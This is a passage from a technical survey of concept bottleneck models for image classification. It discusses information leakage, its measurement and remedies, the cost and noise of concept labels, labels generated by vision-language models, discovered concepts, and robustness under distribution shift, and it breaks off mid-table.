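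This happens because a probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and images of different digits lie at different distances. The scores for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and an image's position along that direction predicts whether its digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. So g was not trained to encode parity, but f could use the information about parity in g's scores. Margeloiu and colleagues' knee results fit this account, since their sequential models matched or beat the true finding in all ten cases, by up to 0.09 of a grade.

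Even meaningless concepts can carry information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues defined concepts by dividing the space of images at random and labelling each image by the side it fell on. With 100 such concepts, f identified even digits with 92% accuracy from the predicted probabilities and 78% from the yes-or-no labels. So if a model's prediction of "increased tremors" is a good guide to Parkinson's disease, a doctor cannot conclude from this that tremors themselves are a good guide.

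Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment, the model had to predict whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but it had labels for only two of them. Someone who knows two of the signs can be sure of the answer when they agree and has to guess when they differ, which gives 75% accuracy. A joint bottleneck with two units exceeded 90% unless λ was large. Mahinpei and colleagues could predict the third quantity's sign from either unit with an AUC of about 0.75, so each unit carried information about it. When a spare unit was added for the missing concept, it did not reliably learn that concept, and the labelled units still leaked.

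### Putting a number on leakage

Concept accuracy cannot reveal leakage, so researchers compare how well the predicted concepts and the true concepts each predict the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) defines a score called LEAK for this comparison.

1. Rank the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first.
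2. Take the first ℓ concepts and train two linear classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true labels and one from the model's predicted values.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. If the difference is negative, count it as zero.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k and average the differences.
5. Divide by the largest average possible, which is 1 minus the average F1 score of the true labels.

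Suppose three concepts have F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 from the true labels and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 from the predictions. The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.133. The true labels average 0.667, which leaves 0.333 to gain, so LEAK is 0.133 / 0.333, or 0.4. The predicted values therefore supply 40% of the information about the answer that the true concepts leave out, as measured by F1. Starting with the weakest concepts makes the test sensitive, because they should be nearly useless on their own.

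Debole and colleagues found that ordinary bottleneck models had a LEAK of 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on computer-drawn shapes and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities. The celebrity task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. The model for shapes had a concept AUC of 0.99, so concepts can leak even when they are predicted almost perfectly. Among the celebrity attributes, "big lips" and "bald" appeared to leak most. Only a minority of men can be identified by actual baldness, but a model's baldness score can also vary with how masculine a face looks.

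LEAK misses leaked information that a linear classifier cannot extract. Other measures use *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They take the information that a concept's predicted value gives about the answer and subtract the information that its true value gives. These measures cover non-linear relationships, but researchers have to estimate the mutual information from samples. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested such a measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate.

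A model can score low on leakage because its answer does not depend on its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage about the answer in four designs, and an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 while an energy-based model scored only 0.002. The energy-based model computes its answer from the image, so it does not rely on extra information in its concepts.

### Rounding concepts to yes or no

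The most direct remedy is to pass f *hard* concepts, which are predictions rounded to 0 or 1, so that the decimals can't carry extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes this as an ad hoc way to impose the limit on information that the architecture was supposed to provide. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. Models with unrounded scores still reached high accuracy, entirely through leakage. Rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

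Rounding also discards legitimate information. A joint space that is barely narrow and one that has almost closed both become "narrowed", and f gets the same input whether or not the prediction was near the threshold. The same work recovers some of this information by running g many times with random units switched off, rounding each prediction and averaging the results. On data with ambiguous concepts, this was more accurate than rounding once, and accuracy stayed near 50% where the concepts were uninformative.

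Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, say the accuracy gap between hard and soft concepts can arise because the list of concepts is insufficient or because the concept predictor g is too simple to represent how concepts occur together. To address the second problem, they predict concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts already predicted. A model that is unsure whether a knee has spurs on both bones or on neither can then avoid reporting a spur on just one. This method makes g more complicated and cannot supply concepts missing from the list.

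### Vectors in place of scores

Other designs give each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, have the network compute two vectors for every concept from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The answer predictor receives the mixture

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

If the model gives a bone spur a probability p of 0.1 but a radiologist sees one, the radiologist can set p to 1, which replaces the mixture with v⁺. Training randomly replaces p with the true label a quarter of the time so that f learns to respond to such corrections.

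Where the concept labels were incomplete, the method was much more accurate than scalar concepts, by up to 45 percentage points on one artificial task. With only six concepts to distinguish 256 classes of celebrity photographs, it was 5 points more accurate than a network without concept labels. Correcting its concepts also worked well, and a few wrong corrections did little harm.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that wrong corrections do little harm because even the wrong vector carries information about the answer. The vectors come from the image, so v⁺ for "white wings" differs from one white-winged bird to the next, and in the paper's plots birds of the same species are close together. Even when the displayed probability is correct, f therefore receives much more information than that probability. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a leakage score of 0.098 for concept embeddings,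 nearly twice that of the ordinary bottleneck, but in only one training run. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that embedding models may even be less interpretable than the bottlenecks they were meant to improve.

### Side channels for missing concepts

The developer can add a *side channel* of unlabelled units next to the concepts to carry the extra information explicitly, and f uses both. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note that this improves accuracy when the concept list is incomplete but reintroduces leakage. Koh and colleagues had foreseen that the side channel might also represent the concept someone is trying to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this effect in such hybrid models, where corrections barely changed accuracy.

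A side channel can be limited to cases that the concepts don't cover. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a clothing-image classifier whose concepts identify trousers and bags but cannot separate, for example, shirts from T-shirts. The side-channel units for some of the identifiable classes were nearly constant, while those for shirts and T-shirts varied a lot. This suggests that the model relied on the side channel mainly for classes its concepts could not separate.

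*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) goes further and argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are usually incomplete and a model without leakage must then be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage *benign* if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss on the model's answer after true labels replace all its concept predictions. The model then does best by reading the concepts from the units that corrections change and using the remaining units for everything else.

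When given only 22 concepts for classifying birds, an independent bottleneck identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid with 500 extra units and the new loss reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept AUC (0.937 against 0.939), and it responded well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. The hybrid shared an average of 4.3 of these with the independent bottleneck, about as many as two independent bottlenecks shared with each other. A hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.0.

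The accuracy and correction results are strong evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin a model's response to corrections. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the model reasons from its concepts, because it ignores the other 517 units, whose small contributions can add up. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such worries that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts. But a bottleneck with hard concepts computes even a wrong answer entirely from the concepts it displays, so a radiologist can see what led to it. With a side channel, the radiologist cannot tell how much of the grade came from the findings.

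Espinosa Zarlenga accepts one objection, that leaked information may include spurious correlations, but treats it as a problem of neural networks in general. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges in the same work that leakage can severely weaken corrections after a distribution shift. This matters because a bottleneck may improve reliability by keeping spurious information out. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks made fewer errors than the standard model when the backgrounds behind the birds changed, but 500 unlabelled units would give the background another way to influence the answer.

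## What concept labels cost, and what happens when they are missing or wrong

Each example needs a label for every concept. With 112 concepts, the 11,788 bird photographs need 1,320,256 concept labels, compared with 11,788 species labels.

If all birds of a species share their attributes, an annotator can fill in one list per species instead of one per photograph. Two hundred lists of 112 attributes take 22,400 judgements, about a fifty-ninth as many. Koh and colleagues trained on species-level labels, but saved no labour because workers had already labelled the individual photographs. Those labels contained many errors, so Koh and colleagues replaced each one with the most common label for the species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. This assumes that males, females and young birds look alike, and it marks the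 wings as black even in photographs that hide them. It would not work for knees, because two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

Kumar and colleagues paid crowd workers about 4 cents for each face label. At that price, the full set of bird labels would cost about $53,000 and the species lists about $900. There are few published figures for expert time, but if a radiologist needed ten seconds per finding, labeling ten findings on each of 36,369 knee x-rays would take about 1,000 hours.

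Labels from AI models cost far less. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) paid $0.14 per concept to have OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge about 1,000 images, shown in grids of 25. At that rate, all 1.32 million bird labels would cost about $185. Showing the model one image at a time would take 25 times as many calls and cost about $4,600, still less than a tenth of the crowd price.

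### Training with some labels missing

A dataset with gaps can still train a concept predictor if the loss skips the gaps. De Santis and colleagues minimize

L = (1/|Ω|) · Σ ℓ(ĉᵢₖ, cᵢₖ), summed over all pairs (i, k) in Ω,

where ĉᵢₖ is the prediction for concept k in image i, cᵢₖ is its label, ℓ is the error on one label, and Ω is the set of image–concept pairs that have a label. If a radiologist has recorded two findings for a knee, that x-ray contributes two terms, and the units for the other eight findings get no concept signal from it. Filling the gaps with "absent" would be simpler, but it would turn missing labels into wrong ones.

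*Semi-supervised training* also uses the unlabelled images. A common method gives each one provisional labels, or *pseudo-labels*, copied from labelled images that resemble it. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) combines an ordinary concept loss on labelled images with a second loss that pulls predictions towards similarity-based pseudo-labels, and tests this with 10% and 40% of the concept labels. Pseudo-labels help only if images that look alike tend to share the concept. If two x-rays look alike because they come from the same scanner, copying a bone-spur label from one to the other teaches the network to associate bone spurs with that scanner.

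The accuracy lost when concept labels are missing depends heavily on the model. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, an ordinary bottleneck identified 65.3% of birds correctly with all the concept labels, 24.1% with a fifth of them and 10.4% with a tenth. Its concept accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 85.5%, but a model that always answered "absent" would score about 80%, because 20% of the labels in this dataset are positive, according to *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026).

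Two other designs did much better with a tenth of the labels. A concept embedding model identified 59.4% of the birds, down from 68.8%. A bottleneck with an extra loss that encourages groups of internal filters to respond alike identified 63.5%, down from 68.7%. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* attributes this to better-organized features. The embedding model also benefits from the extra information in its concept vectors. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

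The ordinary bottleneck does not always collapse either. Debole and colleagues trained one with concept labels for 7% of the bird photographs, and its F1 score on species was 0.63, compared with 0.69 with all the labels. They used sequential training, whereas *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* describes a joint loss. This may be why the results differ so much, though the two experiments also use different measures. Either way, the share of labelled photographs alone is a poor predictor of how much performance drops.

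### Choosing which labels to buy

With a fixed budget, a developer can try to make each label count for many images. *Concepts Worth Having* does this with the features of a large pretrained network, either CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, or DINO, which learned from images alone. The network turns each image into a point in a space where similar images tend to lie close together. An expert labels a few of the points, and a statistical method called a *Gaussian process* spreads the labels to the rest. The influence of one image's label on the prediction for another depends on

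K(a, b) = α² · exp(−‖zₐ − z_b‖² / 2ρ²),

where zₐ and z_b are the positions of the two images. The influence is greatest when the points coincide and fades with distance, and training sets its overall strength α and its range ρ. Where there is no labelled image nearby, the prediction is uncertain, so the method can direct the expert to the concepts it is least sure about.

Debole and colleagues started with 40 fully labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. The table gives the average F1 score on concepts. The last column gives the best result among three methods that use only labels or scores from pretrained models.

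| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 images | Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 images | No human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.71% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

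A few hundred labelled images therefore recovered most of the concept quality that full labelling gives, and slightly exceeded it on skin lesions. Much of this is due to the pretrained features, since a plain linear probe on DINO's features did as well as the Gaussian process on faces and skin lesions. Choosing uncertain concepts also helped, but the method still beat its competitors when it chose at random.

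Uncertainty is useful for choosing which labels to collect next only if the predicted probabilities are close to the actual frequencies. Debole and colleagues measured the gap between the two, where 0 is perfect. Their method scored 0.02 to 0.04, while ordinary bottlenecks trained on all the labels scored 0.32 to 0.41. An ordinary bottleneck's uncertainty would therefore be a worse basis for choosing labels.

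The bird result needs some caution. The 112 attributes usually come with Koh and colleagues' species-level labels, which give every photograph of a species the same list. A random sample of 340 photographs would include most of the 200 species, so if Debole and colleagues used these labels, the method could score well by recognizing a species and copying its list. Labelling all 112 attributes in 340 photographs also takes 38,080 judgements, more than the 22,400 needed to list the attributes of every species.

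### When labels are wrong

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, corrupted the training data by flipping each concept label between present and absent, independently and with a fixed probability. They then trained bottleneck models with a single linear layer from concepts to answer. The table shows how many birds these models identified correctly, first on their own and then when given the true value of every concept.

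| Concept labels flipped | Accuracy | Accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | about 23% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping a tenth of the concept labels lowered accuracy by 16.6 points. That is less surprising given that, with 112 attributes, the average photograph then has 11 wrong labels. When Park and colleagues also changed the species labels at the same rates, accuracy fell only slightly further. They suggest that a single linear layer is too simple to fit random mistakes in the species labels, while the much larger concept predictor can fit mistakes in the concept labels.

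On a dataset of animals, the model's accuracy was originally 86.5%. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 9.4 points, but flipping 40% lowered it to 41.9%.

A simple calculation suggests why the damage accelerates. Suppose a network sees n labels for images that look the same and has to work out whether the concept is present. If annotators flip a share γ of the labels, the expected share marked "present" is 1 − γ when the concept is there and γ when it isn't. The gap between the two cases is 1 − 2γ, while the variance of the observed share is γ(1 − γ)/n. To tell the cases apart with the same reliability, n has to grow in proportion to

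γ(1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ)².

This is 0.14 at 10% noise, 0.44 at 20%, 1.3 at 30% and 6 at 40%, so raising the noise from 10% to 40% multiplies the number of labels needed by about 43. The animal dataset has many more photographs per class than the bird dataset, which probably delayed its collapse.

### Which concepts take the damage

Random flips do the most damage to the labels of rare attributes. If 5% of the photographed birds have an attribute, flipping 10% of its labels leaves 4.5% of the birds correctly labeled "present" and 9.5% falsely labeled "present", so about two thirds of the "present" labels are wrong. Flipping 40% of the labels makes 93% of the "present" labels wrong. Park and colleagues observed that at 40% noise, most attributes appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, however rare they had been before.

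The losses were concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which Park and colleagues call *susceptible* because noise reduced their accuracy by more than the average. At 40% noise, the model predicted these correctly only 39.6% of the time, worse than a coin toss, but predicted the others correctly 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the clean model's decision were all susceptible.

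Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts may be more ambiguous. Another possibility is that a network trained on noisy labels defaults to predicting "absent". It would then be right about the roughly 80% of attributes a typical species lacks, but wrong about the attributes the species has, which are the ones that identify it. This would also explain how average concept accuracy could stay at 85.4% while the model named almost no birds correctly.

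Even with every concept set to its true value at test time, the model trained at 40% noise reached only 53.1%, well below the 74.3% that the clean model achieved without corrections. It fell short because its answer layer had also learned from corrupted concepts. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" lost nearly all of its weight, and "orange upper tail" acquired a negative one. A developer would have to refit that layer on clean concept values, although for birds one reliable list of concepts per species might be enough.

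At 20% noise, correcting ten concepts at random raised accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten concepts the model was least certain about raised it to 82.0%. At 40% noise, accuracy after the same ten corrections was only 10.7%.

### Training for robustness to noise

Park and colleagues also tried *sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm. It minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w:

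min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ].

At each step, the procedure moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This is meant to discourage the network from fitting individual mislabelled images, because a network that has fitted them tends to have a loss that rises steeply around its weights.

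| Concept labels flipped | Birds, ordinary training | Birds, sharpness-aware | Animals, ordinary training | Animals, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 54.2% | 82.3% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 41.9% | 46.5% |

The method helped in every case, but on birds it helped most when there was no noise, so much of its benefit there seems to come from improving training in general rather than from reducing the harm done by bad labels. On animals, the gain grew with the noise, from 1.3 points to 4.7. Accuracy on the susceptible bird concepts rose by about 4 points at both noise levels, but at 40% noise it was still below 44%. When Park and colleagues applied the method to concept embedding models, it made almost no difference to accuracy on those concepts.

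### How far random flips resemble human error

Human mistakes are rarely independent. According to De Santis and colleagues, each of the original bird labels came from a single non-expert worker, and many attributes, such as a red belly and a rufous one, are hard to tell apart. A worker may confuse those two but is unlikely to report a red belly on a blue bird. Random flips make both mistakes equally often. They also add far more false reports than a careful person would, because most attributes are absent from most birds. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect of a given error rate on the final answer.

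In another respect, random flips are the easier problem, because they can cancel out. The dataset has about 59 photographs per species. If annotators mislabelled 20% of them at random, a majority vote within the species would almost never be wrong, and at 40% it would be wrong about 6% of the time. Voting cannot remove a mistake that most annotators share. If they all call rufous bellies red, the network will learn a consistent concept that covers both colours. Its answers may be almost as accurate, but the concept no longer matches its name, and anyone who corrects it will be using a different definition from the network's.

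Park and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification. They also tested a case where concept labels could be wrong only if the species label was wrong too. The model's uncertainty still indicated which concepts were susceptible, but they describe even this pattern of errors as simple compared with real data.

The type of noise matters as well as the amount. *CI-CBM* (2026), which describes a bottleneck that learns new classes over time, adds Gaussian noise to the concept scores during training and reports only a marginal loss of accuracy. This noise averages out to zero, so concepts that are present still score higher on average than those that are absent. Flipping labels changes the averages. If 40% of labels are flipped, the average label is 0.6 for a concept that is present and 0.4 for one that is absent, instead of 1 and 0.

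### Labels written by other models

Many developers now get concept labels from *vision-language models*, which learn from images together with text. Some methods ask such a model whether a concept is present in an image. Others use CLIP to score how well the image matches a phrase such as "a bird with black wings", then train the concept units to reproduce the score.

In 2025, Debole and colleagues compared three of these annotators with human labels. Precision is the share of an annotator's "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share of present concepts it finds. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

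| Annotator | Shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The results on shapes were worst, even though the concepts were simple ones like colour and form. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn scenes looked too different from the annotators' training images.

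Poor concepts often had little effect on the answers. Label-free CBM, which learns from CLIP's scores, had F1 scores for its answers of 0.96 on shapes, 0.99 on faces and 0.68 on birds, compared with 0.99, 0.95 and 0.69 for a bottleneck trained on human labels. Its concept scores were much lower, at 0.31, 0.41 and 0.25, compared with 0.99, 0.75 and 0.91 for the bottleneck.

Debole and colleagues report these concept scores as AUC, but values so far below 0.5 would mean the concepts were much worse than random guesses. *Concepts Worth Having* reports concept AUCs of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.45 for the same method, compared with 0.99, 0.93 and 0.97 for human labels. These newer figures are easier to believe and lead to the same conclusion.

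A model can answer well even when its concept labels are meaningless, as an experiment by De Santis and colleagues shows. They replaced all the concept names in VLG-CBM, a method that gets its labels from Grounding DINO, with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The model still identified birds about as well as an unrestricted network, using only one or two concepts per decision. It could do this because VLG-CBM assigns each concept to particular species in advance and looks for it only in photographs of those species. A concept that can be present in just one species is nearly a label for that species, whatever its name. When they had every concept checked in every photograph, accuracy dropped, and real names did slightly better than random ones as long as each decision used few concepts.

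The same practice might explain Grounding DINO's high precision on birds. If Debole and colleagues asked about an attribute only for species that have it, and treated the species-level labels as ground truth, nearly every "present" answer would automatically count as correct.

The models used as annotators in the 2025 comparison are now old. De Santis and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which is also well behind the best models of late 2026, on 293 bird attributes with 25 photographs for each. It agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when it also saw 25 example photographs. Showing it the test photographs one at a time raised agreement to 74.0%.

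These figures are hard to interpret. The human labels are unreliable, which limits the agreement any annotator can reach, but always answering "absent" would have scored about 80% if present attributes were as rare in these photographs as they are among the usual 112. The comparison does show that example images and single-image questions help, and that single-image questions add about 4.5 points of agreement at 25 times the price.

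Researchers already use newer models to extend human annotation. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for the visual reasons that models give, uses GPT-5.4 to find visible concepts that the existing labels missed. GPT-5.4 can choose only from a fixed list of 3,011 concepts, each approved by at least two of three language models. The added labels make the annotation more complete, but agreement between models doesn't replace checking a sample against experts, because models can share a mistake just as crowd workers can. The case for checking is strong for skin lesions, where the methods without human labels in *Concepts Worth Having* had concept AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.57, little or no better than guessing.

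### Concepts found inside a trained network

Developers can also take a network trained only on answers, look for concepts it has formed, and name them. This avoids a common problem with concept lists written by language models, which can include concepts no image could show. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" on such a list for photographs of skin lesions.

Their method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active units. It turns the activations a into a longer or shorter list of non-negative numbers h, rebuilds an approximation â from h, and minimizes

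‖a − â‖² + λ · Σⱼ hⱼ.

The first term keeps the information in the activations. The second penalizes active units, so that each image uses only a few and, ideally, each unit responds to one recognizable thing. De Santis and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Remove units that are almost never active.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a unit and ten that do not, and ask it to name the difference.
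3. Have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images for the named concept.
4. Train a new concept layer on those labels with the loss that skips gaps, then train a sparse answer layer on top.

De Santis and colleagues include the third step because a unit's name is only a guess about what the unit detects. They prefer to train a concept that matches the name rather than use the score the unit already gives every image. For birds, naming and labelling 278 concepts cost about $44. The resulting model, in which about five concepts account for nearly all of each decision, identified 73.7% of birds, against 76.7% for the original network. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, the figures were 72.2% and 76.2%.

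An earlier method, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), used no concept labels or names. It approximated a network's activations as the product of two non-negative matrices, one listing the concepts and the other recording how much of each concept an image contains. The resulting classifier came within 2 points of the original network on ImageNet and used an average of 21 of 3,000 concepts per image. A person has to look at the images that contain a concept to find out what it means.

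Checking thousands of concepts by eye is impractical, so *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small set before naming any. It repeatedly adds the concept that best accounts for the remaining disagreement between the bottleneck and its teacher, the original network. Across six image datasets, this selected an average of 145 concepts, and accuracy averaged 0.4 points below the teacher's. An automated agent then proposes names, partly by editing images to test what each concept responds to. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names.

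### What is lost when nobody specifies the concepts

A radiologist who wants a unit for bone spurs may not get one, because the original network may never have separated spurs from other features, or the autoencoder may have missed them. Human labels can teach a network distinctions that it would not have learned from grades alone, but discovered concepts are limited to what the network has already learned from those grades.

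Accuracy also becomes hard to measure, because nobody has defined the right answer. De Santis and colleagues tested whether their concept layer could predict GPT-4.1's labels on new images and obtained an AUC of 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions. They note that these scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. If GPT-4.1 misapplies a name consistently, the score will still be high. In one case, they think GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting on images of moles and named concepts after the surrounding skin tone.

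Most importantly for generalization, the method inherits the original network's shortcuts. Stammer and colleagues choose concepts because they reproduce the original network's behaviour, and they acknowledge that the bottleneck will rely on any shortcut that network uses. If a network detected collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, their method would probably select a concept for chest drains. That could be useful, because a doctor who saw "chest drain" among a few dozen concepts would know something was wrong and could remove the concept. But this correction would depend on the doctor's medical knowledge, which the discovered concepts do not contain.

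## Concept-supervised models on shifted data

A network can use the background of a photograph to predict a concept, just as it can to predict the answer. Concept labels make a model more reliable only if they discourage this. Koh and colleagues used TravelingBirds to test whether they do. In this version of the bird dataset, the background indicates the species during training but is misleading at test time.

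### Birds on the wrong background

Each bird was cut out of its photograph and pasted onto a picture of a place. In the training images, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place. The test images used a shuffled pairing, so black-billed cuckoos, which had always appeared on forest paths in training, might appear in coffee shops.

The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the test birds in TravelingBirds. The independent and joint bottlenecks misidentified 48.2%, and the sequential bottleneck 49.6%. The standard model had been more accurate than the bottlenecks on ordinary photographs. It had the same architecture and training images as the bottlenecks, but no concept labels. Koh and colleagues report no TravelingBirds result for their model with concept labels and no bottleneck, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the bottleneck.

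Their explanation is that many species share each concept. In training, a species appears on only one kind of background, so the correlation between the two is 1. If 40 of the 200 species have black wings, and each species has equally many photographs, black wings appear on 40 kinds of background. The correlation between black wings and any one of them is

(0.005 − 0.005 × 0.2) / √(0.005 × 0.995 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14.

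A unit that responds to forest paths is therefore a good cuckoo detector but a poor detector of black wings.

Sharing a concept across species makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. The 40 backgrounds predict black wings perfectly, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels. A network that memorized all 40 could get the concept right from the background alone. The bottlenecks may have done some of this, since they got about 7% of concepts wrong on TravelingBirds, or about eight per bird, compared with 3% on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues call the test a toy experiment and stress that any benefit depends on the choice of concepts and the kind of shift.

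### When to expect a benefit

A bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no concepts can give a wrong answer for just two reasons. Either it predicted a concept wrongly, or its answer layer f gives the wrong answer even for the true concepts. On shifted data, therefore,

P(ŷ ≠ y) ≤ P(ĉ ≠ c) + P(f(c) ≠ y).

The term P(ĉ ≠ c) stays small if the concept predictor does not rely on whatever has changed. The bottleneck has an advantage here only if the concepts are less tied to the spurious feature than the answer is. The term P(f(c) ≠ y) stays small if the link from concepts to answer is stable under the shift. The link is guaranteed to be stable in TravelingBirds, because replacing the background behind a cuckoo with a coffee shop does not change its wings.

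The advantage can disappear even when that link is stable. For example, suppose species A has black wings and a long bill, B has only the black wings, C has only the long bill, and D has neither. Each unit learns whichever single cue best predicts its training label. It can identify wing color or bill length correctly in 90% of photographs, and the background in all of them.

If each of the four species appears against its own background in the training photographs (an airport, a bakery, a quarry or a stadium), the standard model learns to identify species by background and gets every bird wrong when the species swap places. Two species have black wings, so the presence or absence of any one background predicts black wings correctly at most 75% of the time. The wing is a better cue, so the bottleneck learns to use the bird's features instead. If it gets each concept right 90% of the time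 and its errors on wings and bills are independent, it gets both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of photographs, before and after the swap.

Now suppose the same species each have their own background: a sunny beach, a cloudy beach, a sunny forest or a cloudy forest. "Beach" then perfectly predicts black wings, and "sunny" a long bill. Even though all the concept labels are correct, the concept units learn the scenery, and the bottleneck gets every bird wrong after the swap, just like the standard model.

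It is hard to know in advance which of these situations a real dataset resembles. De Santis and colleagues note that there is still no systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation, because people can interpret the answer layer but not the concept predictor.

### Other tests on photographs

Concept supervision helped much less in a milder test than TravelingBirds. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) gave each bird species a background colour that appeared behind it in 80% of training photographs but only 30% of test photographs. The standard model identified 27.7% of the test birds, the independent bottleneck 30.9% and the joint bottleneck 32.9%, with results varying by two to three points between runs. A model that used only the colour could score about 30%, so all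 three probably relied on it heavily. The paper's own design reached 36.2%. It also trains the concept network to predict the species directly and pushes the representations of different concepts apart.

They then trained models to predict gender from celebrity photographs in which blond hair was correlated with being a woman. On a test set with more blond men, the independent and sequential bottlenecks scored 76.2% and 76.1%, no better than the standard model's 76.3%. With only two classes, an attribute that is much more common in one gender can be almost as strongly correlated with hair colour as gender is. The joint bottleneck reached 80.1%, but its concepts can most easily carry extra information, so strict reliance on the concepts does not explain the gain.

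Bottlenecks did not help with fog, blur and other image corruptions either. The standard model averaged 63.3% over seven corruptions of the bird photographs, and the three ordinary bottlenecks averaged between 61.8% and 63.4%. All three did worse than the standard model on images of cancer cells. Fog obscures a bird's wing as well as its species, so there is little reason to expect concept predictions to be more robust than species predictions. None of these comparisons includes a model with concept labels but no bottleneck.

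Results under deliberate attack are also mixed. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that bottlenecks resist geometric perturbations of the input better but are more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts, and do not make predictions more robust across all tasks.

### Hospitals and patient groups

Medical images provide a harder test with better controls. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) builds ten datasets in which a patient group predicts the diagnosis. For example, the training images with a condition might all come from men and those without it from women, and the test images reverse this pairing. Five datasets use chest x-rays and five use skin lesions. The groups differ in sex, age, race or skin colour, position or body site, and hospital or data source.

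The KnoBo model gets its concepts from medical literature. GPT-4 proposes 150 questions based on passages from research articles, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" For x-rays, another language model answers these questions from the written reports that accompany a separate collection of images. Those answers become the labels for training one small classifier per concept, and a linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the concepts.

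The table shows average accuracy when the pairing is the same as in training and when it is reversed. Every model uses the same medical pretraining data. LSL also learns from the data used to train KnoBo's concept classifiers, but it has no bottleneck. PCBM-h uses KnoBo's list of concepts but scores them by a different method, and it has a side channel.

| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed |
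|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
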